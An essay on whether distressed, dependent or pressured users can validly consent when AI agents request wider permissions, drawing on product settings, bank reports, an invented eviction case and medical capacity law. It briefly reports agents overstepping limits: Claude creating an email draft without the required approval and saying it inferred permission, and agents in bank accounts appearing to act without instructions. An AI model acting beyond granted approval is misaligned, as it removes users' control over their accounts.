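# Consent from vulnerable users when an AI agent asks for broader authority

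## What is an AI agent asking for when it asks for more authority?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It can open the person's mailbox, fill in a form on a website or buy a train ticket. It needs permission to do these things, and agents often ask for more than the person first gave. Some of the people they ask are frightened, depend heavily on the assistant, or have someone beside them telling them to agree. Their agreement gives the agent the same access as anyone else's would, but it justifies what the agent then does only if it is valid consent, meaning that an informed person with the capacity to decide gave it freely.

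Chatbots answer questions and look things up. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) shows how agents differ with an example from office email: a chatbot helps someone word a reply, whereas an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what its owner might want to say and send the answer. The agent works out the reply using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model can call tools, which are pieces of ordinary software, to do things such as read a calendar or submit a payment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents in much the same terms.

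Two recent products fit the definition. Meta launched Muse for American adults in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. OpenAI launched agents called dots three weeks later. According to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. Only Pro subscribers could use dots at first. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to users in the UK (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

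### How permissions work

A permission is a rule that lets an agent use certain data or take a certain kind of action. An agent's authority is all the permissions it holds at a given moment.

ChatGPT separates access to an app from approval to use that access, and users can easily confuse the two. A user gives ChatGPT access by signing in to an account, such as email, and connecting it. The approval setting determines when ChatGPT must ask before using that connection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads or changes anything in the app. "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also permits changes that the system rates as minor. "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts for every action the app supports. OpenAI warns that this last option carries elevated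 risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app or account. Some actions may get extra review, including sending an email, deleting a file, buying something and sharing health or financial details.

When ChatGPT needs permission, it shows a card with the name of the app and the proposed action. The user can decline or allow the action once. Some personal accounts also show an "Always allow" button, which approves this action and supported later ones. Pressing it gives the agent standing authority, which lasts beyond the current task and lets the agent act without asking again. Choosing a stricter setting later does not disconnect the account; the user has to do that separately.

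The same label can mean different things in different products. In the French company Mistral's Work assistant, "Always allow" applies only to the current session, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*.

An agent's authority can also grow without a request. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Anthropic's chatbot Claude set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking for approval, and the browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as needing none. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder. These products change quickly, so these particular faults may be gone by now. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem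 "authority drift", in which what the agent can do becomes broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than what the user originally granted. An explicit request for more authority at least produces an answer that someone can review later.

### Five ways authority can grow

An agent may ask for access to data it could not see before. In May 2026 OpenAI let some American subscribers link their bank accounts to ChatGPT, and Quartz (2026) reported that the chatbot could then analyse balances, transactions and debts but could not move money. This kind of access exposes more of the user's private information but leaves their savings untouched.

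An agent may ask to take new kinds of action, such as sending the replies it drafts. This is a bigger change than it looks, because a draft does no harm until it is sent, and sending can't be undone. Mistral tells its users that the stop button may not interrupt a running action, and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system.

An agent may ask for a higher spending limit. For many agents, the first step is being allowed to spend anything at all. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents called dots pay merchants in the US. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says every purchase will have a security check, and *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) gives face and fingerprint scans as examples. In a statement that Steele quotes, OpenAI says it expects users in time to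 "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits they set by amount, category or period.

An agent may ask for permission that lasts beyond the current task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that access to sensitive systems last only as long as the job that needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "unscoped delegation" for the opposite case, where the agent can reuse the same authority from one task to the next.

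An agent may ask to *stop confirming each step with the user*. This change affects how much authority the other four give it. Suppose an agent may spend up to £1,500 a month and its user approves each payment. The limit is then a backstop, and one careless yes authorises at most one payment. Without those approvals, the agent may spend up to £1,500 each month based on its own judgement of what the user wants. If the permission has no end date, a single yes covers up to £18,000 in the first year.

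Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks that users will stop approving every purchase, and should, because an agent that needs such approval is only a faster checkout button. Users would instead approve an instruction and leave the individual payments to the agent. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so it is unclear who should bear the loss. Wagman writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and a user who stops confirming purchases gives the agent authority to do both.

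### Who starts the request, and who gains

The model may initiate the request. An agent may find partway through a task that it lacks a permission, and pause to ask for it. In an example from the software company Unify's documentation, the assistant says it is ready to update 14 customer records and asks whether to go ahead. That request covers one batch of work. A model can also propose something broader without being prompted, and OpenAI advertises dots as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks.

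A request for more authority may come from the product's design instead of the agent. If every approval card has an "Always allow" button, the user can grant standing authority each time a card appears, whether or not the task calls for it. A designer chose to include that button months earlier, with no particular user in mind.

Sometimes the user, rather than the agent, proposes broader authority. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks for a small budget that ChatGPT could spend on planned purchases and gift-like surprises, within rules the user would set. Some people want this, and wanting to give an agent more authority is not in itself a sign of trouble.

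The user mostly stands to gain time and relief from chores. Hed Kovetz, a security specialist who refuses to give any commercial agent access to personal email or bank details, still told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that help with ordering things and paying bills would be very welcome. But the access that makes the agent useful also makes it dangerous, as Joe Sullivan, once Facebook's chief security officer, points out in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). He advises people to "start narrow" and add access only as the agent earns trust.

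The company also gains from broader authority. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but a platform that later earns fees or advertising money from merchants will have an interest in what its agents buy, and users will not be able to see that interest. Even without such fees, an assistant that already handles a user's post and payments is presumably harder to leave than one that only chats. These interests don't make a request improper, but they mean that the company asking usually has a stake in the answer.

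### Agents inside US bank accounts

In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk. Customers had mostly let the agents in themselves. Mills told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases a customer had given a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted, against the bank's terms. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the user. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions.

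The banks responded by restricting agents' access. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or carry out transactions, though customers can still share read-only information through certain providers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready.

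These claims warrant some caution. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources, who describe access and alarm more than actual losses, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The banks also have money at stake. Three of them, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. If agents moved customers' idle cash to accounts that earned more, and the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, they would spend $47 billion a year by Albu's figures, close to half their combined earnings.

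A read-only link only lets an agent view account data. A customer who types a banking password into an agent may let it do everything the login allows, including moving money, for as long as the password works. The agent may then gain new data, new actions and an open-ended term all at once, with no spending limit except the bank's own. Neither Mills nor Albu describes the customers, so we don't know how many shared their passwords calmly and how many did so late at night with a bill overdue.

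### Distress, dependence and pressure

Three conditions can cast doubt on a user's consent. *Distress* is acute fear, grief, shame or exhaustion at the time of the request. *Dependence* is practical or emotional reliance on the assistant strong enough to make refusing it hard. *Pressure* is anything outside the person that pushes them to agree, such as a relative's urging, a deadline or the way the request is framed.

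Panic, pressure and dependence arise from a person's circumstances and can pass, so they count as situational vulnerability rather than a fixed trait. Someone who panics on Monday night may think clearly by Wednesday, and pressure can end when a deadline passes or a pushy relative goes home. Dependence builds up over months and changes more slowly, but it can ease when the person finds other help. Standing authority does not fade in the same way, so authority that a person grants an agent during a crisis can still be in force months later.

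The conditions also reinforce one another. An eviction notice both frightens a person and gives them a deadline. Someone with few people to call will rely more on an assistant, and will have nobody around to question it when it asks for more authority.

### Dana's case

The following case is invented. It assumes slightly more than current products offer, since ChatGPT Wallet is available only in the US and still requires a check on each purchase.

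Dana lives in the UK and uses an AI assistant that is allowed to read her email and draft replies. One evening she receives an eviction notice. At 1 a.m. that night, the assistant asks her for standing authority to send messages in her name and to pay up to £1,500 a month without asking. The authority would have no end date.

| | Now | After a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her email | Her email, and an account to pay from |
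| Actions | Reads and drafts | Also sends and pays |
| Spending | None | Up to £1,500 a month |
| Duration | No standing authority to send or pay | Until she withdraws it |
| Confirmation | Dana sends every reply herself | None |

The case has three versions. The notice, the hour and the request are the same in each.

(a) Dana is distressed but not otherwise vulnerable. She is alone that night but has friends and family she could ring in the morning, and she does not especially rely on the assistant.

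(b) Dana is distressed, and she has relied on the assistant every day for eight months. She has few other people to turn to.

(c) Dana is distressed, and her brother is beside her, urging her to say yes. The assistant tells her that it cannot meet a 9 a.m. deadline unless she agrees. That claim may or may not be true.

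## What makes consent valid in medicine, and does the standard fit software permissions?

Consent changes what another person may do. If your neighbour drives off in your car, your prior agreement makes it borrowing rather than theft. Philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, and *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) explains it with the same contrast between borrowing and stealing.

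Consent makes an act permissible only within the scope of what the person agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that one person consents to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. If Dana agreed that her assistant could pay her rent arrears, a hotel booking would fall outside her consent. But the request she gets at 1 a.m. mentions only messages in her name and payments of up to £1,500 a month, a description so loose that very little falls outside it. The request would have this defect however calm Dana was.

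Dana's consent would also do two different things. By letting the assistant look at an account, she gives up her right to complain that it looked. By letting it send messages and make payments, she gives it the power to act in her name, so her landlord can treat its messages as hers and a merchant can keep the money. A patient who agrees to surgery gives up the right to complain about being cut, but does not usually let the surgeon make commitments in the patient's name. The medical standard for consent was developed for intrusions like surgery, so it fits permission to look at Dana's accounts better than permission to send messages or spend money for her.

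### From the Nuremberg Code to the consent form

For most of history, doctors practiced without a consent standard. One Hippocratic text from the fifth century BC advised them to conceal most things from the patient. The modern doctrine began in response to crimes committed in research. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, which set standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The person must have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose, and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, and cannot delegate that duty with impunity.

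In its 1979 Belmont Report (available in full on the US health department's website as *Read the Belmont Report*), a US national commission based the consent requirement on respect for persons. The commission took respect to mean treating people as able to decide for themselves and also protecting those who are less able to. It recognized that these aims can conflict, and gave prisoners as an example. Barring prisoners from research denies them a choice that other people have, but prison conditions may subtly pressure them to volunteer. The commission called this a dilemma and gave no formula for resolving it. An AI agent faces much the same problem when it asks a distressed user for broader authority.

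*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which someone who understands the matter and is not under another's control deliberately gives permission. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can sign the form without giving the first kind of consent. An approval card in an app records the second kind, since Dana's click satisfies the software's rule whether or not she understands the card.

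### What the doctrine asks for

Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* lists five elements: disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and assent.

Disclosure means telling the person what they need to know. The Nuremberg Code lists the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its methods, the reasonably expected hazards and the likely effects on the person. A permission request that covered the same points would tell Dana that the authority has no end date, why the assistant is asking for it, what could go wrong and how hard it would be to reverse a mistaken payment.

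Nobody can disclose everything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three standards the law has used for how much is enough. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what practitioners customarily mention. American, English and Welsh courts rely on this standard less than they once did, and it would be of little use here because software companies have no settled custom beyond the short approval card. Under the reasonable person standard, doctors must disclose what a sensible patient would want to know. For Dana, that surely includes whether a narrower permission would meet the deadline. Under the individual standard, doctors must disclose what the particular patient would want to know, given their own values. Doctors often struggle with this because they meet patients briefly. An assistant that has read Dana's email for months may know enough to warn her that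 a £1,500 payment could leave her short for rent, though it could use the same knowledge to make its request more persuasive.

The Belmont Report suggests a further standard, the "reasonable volunteer". Someone who joins a study takes on risks they don't need to take, so they may want to know more than a patient who needs treatment. Dana doesn't need to grant open-ended spending authority to get the reply she needs for her landlord, so for that part of the request she is closer to a volunteer than to a patient.

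Understanding is a separate element of consent because people can hear a full explanation and still miss the point. Volunteers in medical trials often overlook that they may be given a placebo. Longer forms can make this worse. The Belmont Report makes investigators responsible for checking that the subject has understood, and warns against fast, disorganised explanations that leave too little time to think. Under the report, the duty to check grows with the risk.

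Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires the person to actually understand. Some hold that a clear explanation and a fair chance to absorb it are enough, because the person asking has then done their part. Others reply that a researcher who sees that a volunteer has missed a serious risk should explain it again. On the first view, a well-written card might be enough for Dana even if panic kept her from following it. But a fair chance depends on timing as well as wording, and a request at 1 a.m. hardly gives her one if it could have waited until morning.

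Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, undue influence, and other influence that takes control of the decision away from the person.

Assent is the act of agreeing, whether by signing a form or just holding out an arm for the needle. A patient can also withdraw it, and a surgeon who hears a patient do so should normally stop. A sale is different, because someone who has sold a car can't undo the sale by changing their mind. A software permission falls somewhere between the two, since Dana can end the assistant's authority from now on but can't recall a message her landlord has read.

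Consent must meet all these tests, but a patient's refusal usually stands even when it rests on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an adult who refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, with no time left to correct it. Doctors still may not strap the patient down and operate. So nobody has to assess Dana's state of mind before accepting her refusal. If her consent is in doubt, the assistant keeps the permissions it had at midnight.

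### How far the analogy holds

The case for applying this doctrine to software is that developers, like surgeons, know more about what they are proposing than the person asked to consent. A developer can test how often an agent pays the wrong bill, while Dana sees only a card with two buttons. She may not even know how much access she has already given. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) finds that developers often give agents unrestrained access to system resources, including resources the user's request doesn't require.

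The risk is also personal, although the analogy with medicine is imperfect because a bank balance isn't a body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that he can move if an architect builds him a house he dislikes, but he cannot move out of his body. Dana can replace her assistant and may get her money back. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the consent requirement as covering a person's "private sphere" as well as the body, and eight months of someone's email is very private. Losing a home is also hard to undo.

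According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, robust consent matters more when practitioners have greater conflicts of interest and less supervision. The company behind an AI assistant usually gains when the assistant is given wider authority, and no colleague or ethics committee is watching Dana's screen at 1 a.m.

However, a doctor is a licensed professional who owes the patient duties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, who observed that clinicians work within licensing rules, ethical codes and tacit knowledge that agents cannot yet replicate. Consent is no less important for software, but it has less support. A patient consents to an operation after regulators have approved the drugs, a medical school has trained the surgeon and the surgeon has ruled out the worst options. Dana is having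 a bad night, and her consent may be the only check on the agent's authority.

A more serious difficulty is that treatment is usually one bounded act. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) contrasts consent to a specific procedure, which has known risks, identifiable practitioners and a defined timeframe, with consent to open-ended uses of personal data in AI. The paper is about generative models, such as one trained on a voice actor's audiobook recordings that could later produce a political endorsement in the same voice, but the contrast applies to agents too. At £50 a payment, Dana's consent would cover up to 360 payments in the first year, most of which she could not describe tonight. Some would lead to further commitments, because under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, contracts made by an electronic agent bind the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't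 know about them (*Anumati*, 2026).

Even a small task can spread in this way. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to one restaurant. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. If several agents share the work and the user withdraws consent halfway, some of them may continue the task.

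Medical consent doctrine already accommodates trivial permissions, which are the subject of the last objection, because its requirements become stricter as an intervention becomes riskier, more private or harder to supervise. A nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle before a blood test, even to a patient who clearly knows very little about blood tests, and US rules let review boards waive informed consent for much research that carries minimal risk. An assistant likewise needs no consent interview before it checks the weather. Some duties apply however small the risk, so the nurse still may not lie, or hold down a patient who refuses. But the doctrine has no comparable provision for a single yes that covers hundreds of unforeseen acts.

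### Two closer models

A blood sample can outlast the study it was collected for, so medical research has had to deal with uses nobody foresaw. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in future trials without agreeing to each one. This is called broad consent, which means agreeing to a class of future uses before anyone knows the details. If broad consent is legitimate, valid consent does not always require foreseeing every act, and Dana's consent is not invalid just because she can't predict next March's payments.

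Broad consent depends on conditions that Dana's case lacks. A donated blood sample may be used only for research, which normally undergoes independent review for safety, and the sample gives no one access to the donor's money. Bioethicists are much warier of *carte blanche* consent, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easier to accept a patient asking the doctor to decide unless and until the patient wants to take back control. Dana's spending authority has a cap but no stated purpose, so it is closer to *carte blanche* consent than to consent for a blood sample. A named purpose, such as housing costs, would bring it considerably closer to the blood sample case.

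The other model is a human representative, such as a solicitor, a friend with a power of attorney, or an assistant who books the boss's travel. It suits the part of Dana's request that the medical model handles badly, the power to act in her name. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a user who delegates a task to an AI agent is exercising her own authority through it. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, and to the agent of common law, who owes loyalty, care and obedience to the person they represent and does wrong by exceeding their instructions. These duties explain how people can safely give broad authority without foreseeing each act. You don't need to know every letter your solicitor will write if the solicitor must act in your interest and answer for failing to.

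An AI agent cannot be held accountable in this way. A client can sue a solicitor and a professional body can strike one off, but if an agent behaves badly, Dana can only complain to a company, on terms the company wrote. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser, a tool the user chooses. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a surrogate, since a browser doesn't decide which bill to pay first.

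Another problem with using delegation to settle Dana's case is that a representative's authority comes from the appointment. If Dana was in no state to make a valid appointment, the assistant has no authority to exercise on her behalf, however loyal and careful it is. The representative model describes a good appointment and what should follow from it, but we still need an account of consent to determine whether Dana made one.

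### Three positions on serious permissions

Few people would apply a clinical standard to calendar access. The disagreement is about permissions like the one Dana's assistant wants.

One position is that consent tests should apply in full to serious permissions. Singh proposes consent as the foundation for responsible software agents and sets demanding criteria for it. The person must agree visibly and freely, be mentally fit, pay attention, have true and complete beliefs about the matter, and be neither misled nor subjugated by the party receiving consent. Singh also asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate, and criticises a legal approach that looks only at what the person said. *AI, big data, and the future of consent* (Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi, 2021) also takes biomedical ethics as its measure, and claims that big-data practices seriously erode informed consent.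 This position treats similar risks the same way, but hardly anyone has true and complete beliefs about a complex agent, so the criteria, applied literally, would invalidate most calm users' consent along with Dana's. Applying them only to people who seem upset would deny help to those who may need it most.

A second position is that ordinary agreement suffices for competent adults. People sign leases and take out loans on bad days, and in most commercial dealings the law does not require the seller to disclose every relevant fact or check that the buyer has understood. Chomanski and Lauwaert, in *Online consent* (2024), defend people's consent to privacy policies they haven't read. They start from the right not to know, which some bioethicists use to defend patients who refuse medical information. If a patient may decline the details and still consent, they argue, so may an internet user.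 Pattison and colleagues also see value in delegation, because agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now provide mainly to the wealthy. Dana, who is facing eviction without a lawyer, lacks this kind of help.

This position deserves more sympathy than privacy scholars usually give it, but the right not to know supports it less than it seems to. That right protects someone who has chosen not to hear the details, and a person who clicks through in a panic may not have made that choice. The argument also concerns privacy policies, which mostly let a company collect and use data, whereas a user who lets an agent spend money without reading the details could lose money they need for rent.

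The third position is that consent is not enough, and that authority should be limited by other means. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent gap" between what people agree to and what AI systems later do. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) argues that a data-collection notice can ask for consent in the moment but can't cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and that asking vulnerable people is even harder. More prompts may not help. Jenkins and colleagues expect that users asked to approve every decision would do so out of habit rather than give informed consent, as has happened with cookie banners.

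Alternatives to relying on consent include spending caps, access limited to the current task, and rules about which agents may operate. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model to compare regimes for agents inside users' accounts. They favour protecting an agent's access only if the agent meets checkable standards, such as keeping records and collecting little data. Medicine offers some support for safeguards of this kind. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, which few patients can assess, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that legal and technical safeguards may protect them better than a consent form.

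But limits can't replace consent altogether. An assistant that read Dana's email against her wishes would wrong her even if it kept perfect records and spent nothing, and Zhang and Xu make the user's explicit authorisation one of the conditions for access. Somebody also has to set the limits, and a cap that saves one user from a bad purchase may stop another from paying a deposit on a new flat. Part of the evidence for the consent gap comes from model training, where withdrawing consent is close to impossible because the data has already shaped the model, while disconnecting an agent from a bank account is much easier.

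These positions differ partly over the purpose of consent. If its purpose is to protect people from harm, a better protection can replace it, and limits such as a spending cap look attractive. If its purpose is to leave people in charge of their own lives, no spending cap can replace it, and the dispute is over how good a decision must be to count as the person's own. Defenders of ordinary agreement think a fair opportunity to decide is enough, while defenders of the full tests want the decision itself to be sound.

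The remaining questions are more practical. The full tests are unworkable, even if right in principle, unless someone can reliably tell through a screen that a user doesn't understand or is too frightened to decide. The case for relying on caps and access rules is weaker if they fail when an agent meets a situation their designers didn't expect. Another question is who decides that a permission is serious. All three positions could have accepted a yes if the assistant had asked only to pay a housing adviser £40, once, that night. They disagree because it asked for £1,500 a month with no end date.

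### People who never agreed

Even fully valid consent from Dana would not settle what the assistant may do to other people. Her mailbox holds a friend's address and perhaps news of her sister's illness. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a study of planned EU rules, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis. The study recommends that lawmakers consider a rule proposed by the EU's data protection supervisor, under which processing based on a user's consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data appears in the messages.

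Consent matters more with agents because they can reach so many conversations at once. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can connect to WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and several other services and summarise a user's recent conversations. Those conversations also belong to the other people in them. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate a particular person, recommends building consent controls into the messaging platforms, which can notify the other party, honour a refusal and cut off access later. These controls don't work when an agent reads a copy of the archive on the user's own computer, and no platform can now ask everyone who wrote to Dana ten years ago. Removing names helps but makes the assistant less useful.

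An assistant should need another person's consent when its action would infringe something that belongs to them, such as their money, their confidences or their right not to be deceived. Singh suggests that, ideally, anyone whom an action may adversely affect should consent to it. This is too strong, because Dana's landlord would be worse off if her assistant helped her contest the eviction, and he has no right to veto that. Showing a friend's message to a solicitor who needs it is ordinary, but copying a decade of that friend's messages into a company's systems to draft one letter is much harder to defend.

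In Zhang and Xu's terms, a delegated agent cannot exceed the user's own permissions. If the £1,500 would come from an account that Dana manages for her mother, she can authorise her assistant to spend only what she may spend herself. Nor can she authorise it to forge a reference from a former landlord, because she may not forge one herself. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, reflects this limit. A model can ask for authorisation when permission is the only thing missing, but it should refuse a harmful or prohibited action.

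## Can a distressed person still make the decision?

Dana may hand over her own mailbox and money, but only if she has the capacity to make that decision when the assistant asks. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires others to assume that she does. Anyone who doubts her capacity has to establish that she lacks it, and must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. They cannot treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity.

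The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, describes capacity as "decision-specific and time-specific" in *Circumstances that affect the decision-making process*. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose her lunch but not to sell her house, and a man with a high fever may be unable to do either until he recovers. So any judgment about whether Dana has capacity has to specify the permission and the time.

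Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that a person's inability to decide be caused by an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a page for residents, says that everyone has trouble making decisions from time to time and that the Act is about more than that. An example assessment form from Bradford Connect to Support, a local care website, lists serious trauma and extreme shock as possible causes of an impairment or disturbance. Neither page settles the law, but together they suggest that a tenant frightened by an eviction notice probably keeps her legal capacity, while someone in deep shock might not.

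If Dana could not follow what she was agreeing to, her yes justifies very little ethically, whether or not her fear meets the legal definition.

### The four abilities

Much of the research on capacity uses a model by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who drew it largely from American court cases. To have capacity under this model, a person needs to be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) gives doctors questions to ask about each ability.

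To test *understanding*, the doctor explains the illness and the treatment, then asks the patient to repeat the explanation in their own words, including the alternatives and the option of no treatment. The equivalent for a permission request would be to ask the user what more the agent could do if they agreed, what might go wrong, and what would happen if they refused.

*Appreciation* means applying the facts to yourself. A patient may know that untreated gangrene kills people and still not believe that his own foot is gangrenous. One of Appelbaum's questions is "What do you believe will happen if you are not treated?" Similarly, a user may know that agents sometimes pay the wrong bill without believing that her own agent could do so with her rent money.

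To test *reasoning*, the doctor asks why the patient prefers one option to another. Appelbaum stresses that the test concerns how people reach a decision, because patients have the right to make choices that others find unreasonable. A user who says she would rather risk a mistaken payment than face her bills every week has given a reason, even if the agent's maker disagrees with it.

*Expressing a choice* means stating a preference. Frequent reversals caused by a psychiatric or neurological condition may indicate incapacity. An approval card provides evidence of only this ability.

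Researchers often measure these abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview that takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes. The interviewer adapts it to the decision the patient faces and scores the answers, giving up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation and 8 for reasoning. The scores aren't combined into a total and there is no validated pass mark, so someone still has to judge whether the patient can decide.

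Without help, doctors are not very good at judging whether a patient can make a decision. Appelbaum describes an experiment in which five doctors watched videotaped assessments and agreed about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Giving doctors specific legal standards raised the kappa to 0.46. Appelbaum also cites a study of 302 acutely ill medical inpatients, which estimated that as many as 48% could not validly consent to treatment. Their clinical teams had identified only about a quarter of these patients. Since doctors miss so many cases in person, software probably wouldn't find them easily from a conversation.

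Few people would sit through a 20-minute interview before letting an agent pay the gas bill, but shorter checks exist. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* suggests that researchers choose a few questions in advance, such as how taking part would affect the person, and ask them in conversation. An agent would learn more about how well Dana understands a permission from a question like that than from another button.

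### What mental illness does to capacity

A diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone can decide. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 reviews of research on schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and other severe conditions. It concluded that up to three-quarters of patients may be able to make decisions about their treatment.

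That figure is at the optimistic end of the range. One of their reviews, covering 37 studies of mixed psychiatric patients, found that a median of 71% had capacity for treatment decisions. Another, on schizophrenia and related disorders, found a median of 48%. A third estimated that 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked capacity, against 34% in general medical settings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between individual studies, partly because they used different tests on different kinds of patients.

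The measured rate of incapacity depends heavily on who gets tested. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, staff found that the patient lacked capacity in 63.6% of the psychiatric admissions they assessed. But they had recorded an assessment for only 14% of admissions for schizophrenia and 6.5% of those for depression and neurotic disorders. Presumably they assessed the patients they were already worried about.

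Calcedo-Barba and colleagues also looked at gambling tasks, which resemble granting a spending permission more than treatment decisions do. People with psychosis did moderately worse than healthy people and gave more weight to rewards than to losses. But the reviews found that patients' difficulties were often temporary, and that simpler information and training helped.

Depression is more relevant to Dana, because it affects mood more obviously than it affects understanding. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviewed 17 papers. In the best prevalence study among them, 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide on treatment, with a margin of error from 20% to 44%. More severe depression was associated with less capacity. Appelbaum notes that milder depression treated outside hospital may not reduce capacity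 at all.

The answer also depends on which abilities a test measures. In a study of 92 people in hospital with major depression, 5% had impaired understanding, 12% had impaired appreciation, and 24% were impaired in at least one of understanding, appreciation and reasoning. According to *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, this research defined impairment as a score two standard deviations below the mean. A check that only asked Dana to repeat the terms of the permission would miss most of the problems found in that group.

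Hindmarch and colleagues describe an explanation by the psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern of how low mood could interfere with appreciation. A person in an extreme emotional state can become so certain of one future that they cannot consider any other. They may appear to deliberate, and even give reasons, but no evidence changes their belief. Someone who has just opened an eviction notice may be equally certain that she will be on the street by the weekend, although in England a landlord normally needs a court order before evicting a tenant. This is an ordinary mistake, but it would be worrying if she could not take in the correction.

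Hindmarch and colleagues also review the work of Carl Elliott, a bioethicist who describes how some severely depressed people understand a risk but do not care what happens to them. Elliott thinks we cannot hold such people accountable for the choice. Hindmarch and colleagues find the idea useful, but they say this indifference is hard to separate from low self-esteem, which is common and does not by itself remove capacity. A tired person who says "just pay whoever you need to" may not care much about her savings that night, but that alone is weak evidence that she can't decide.

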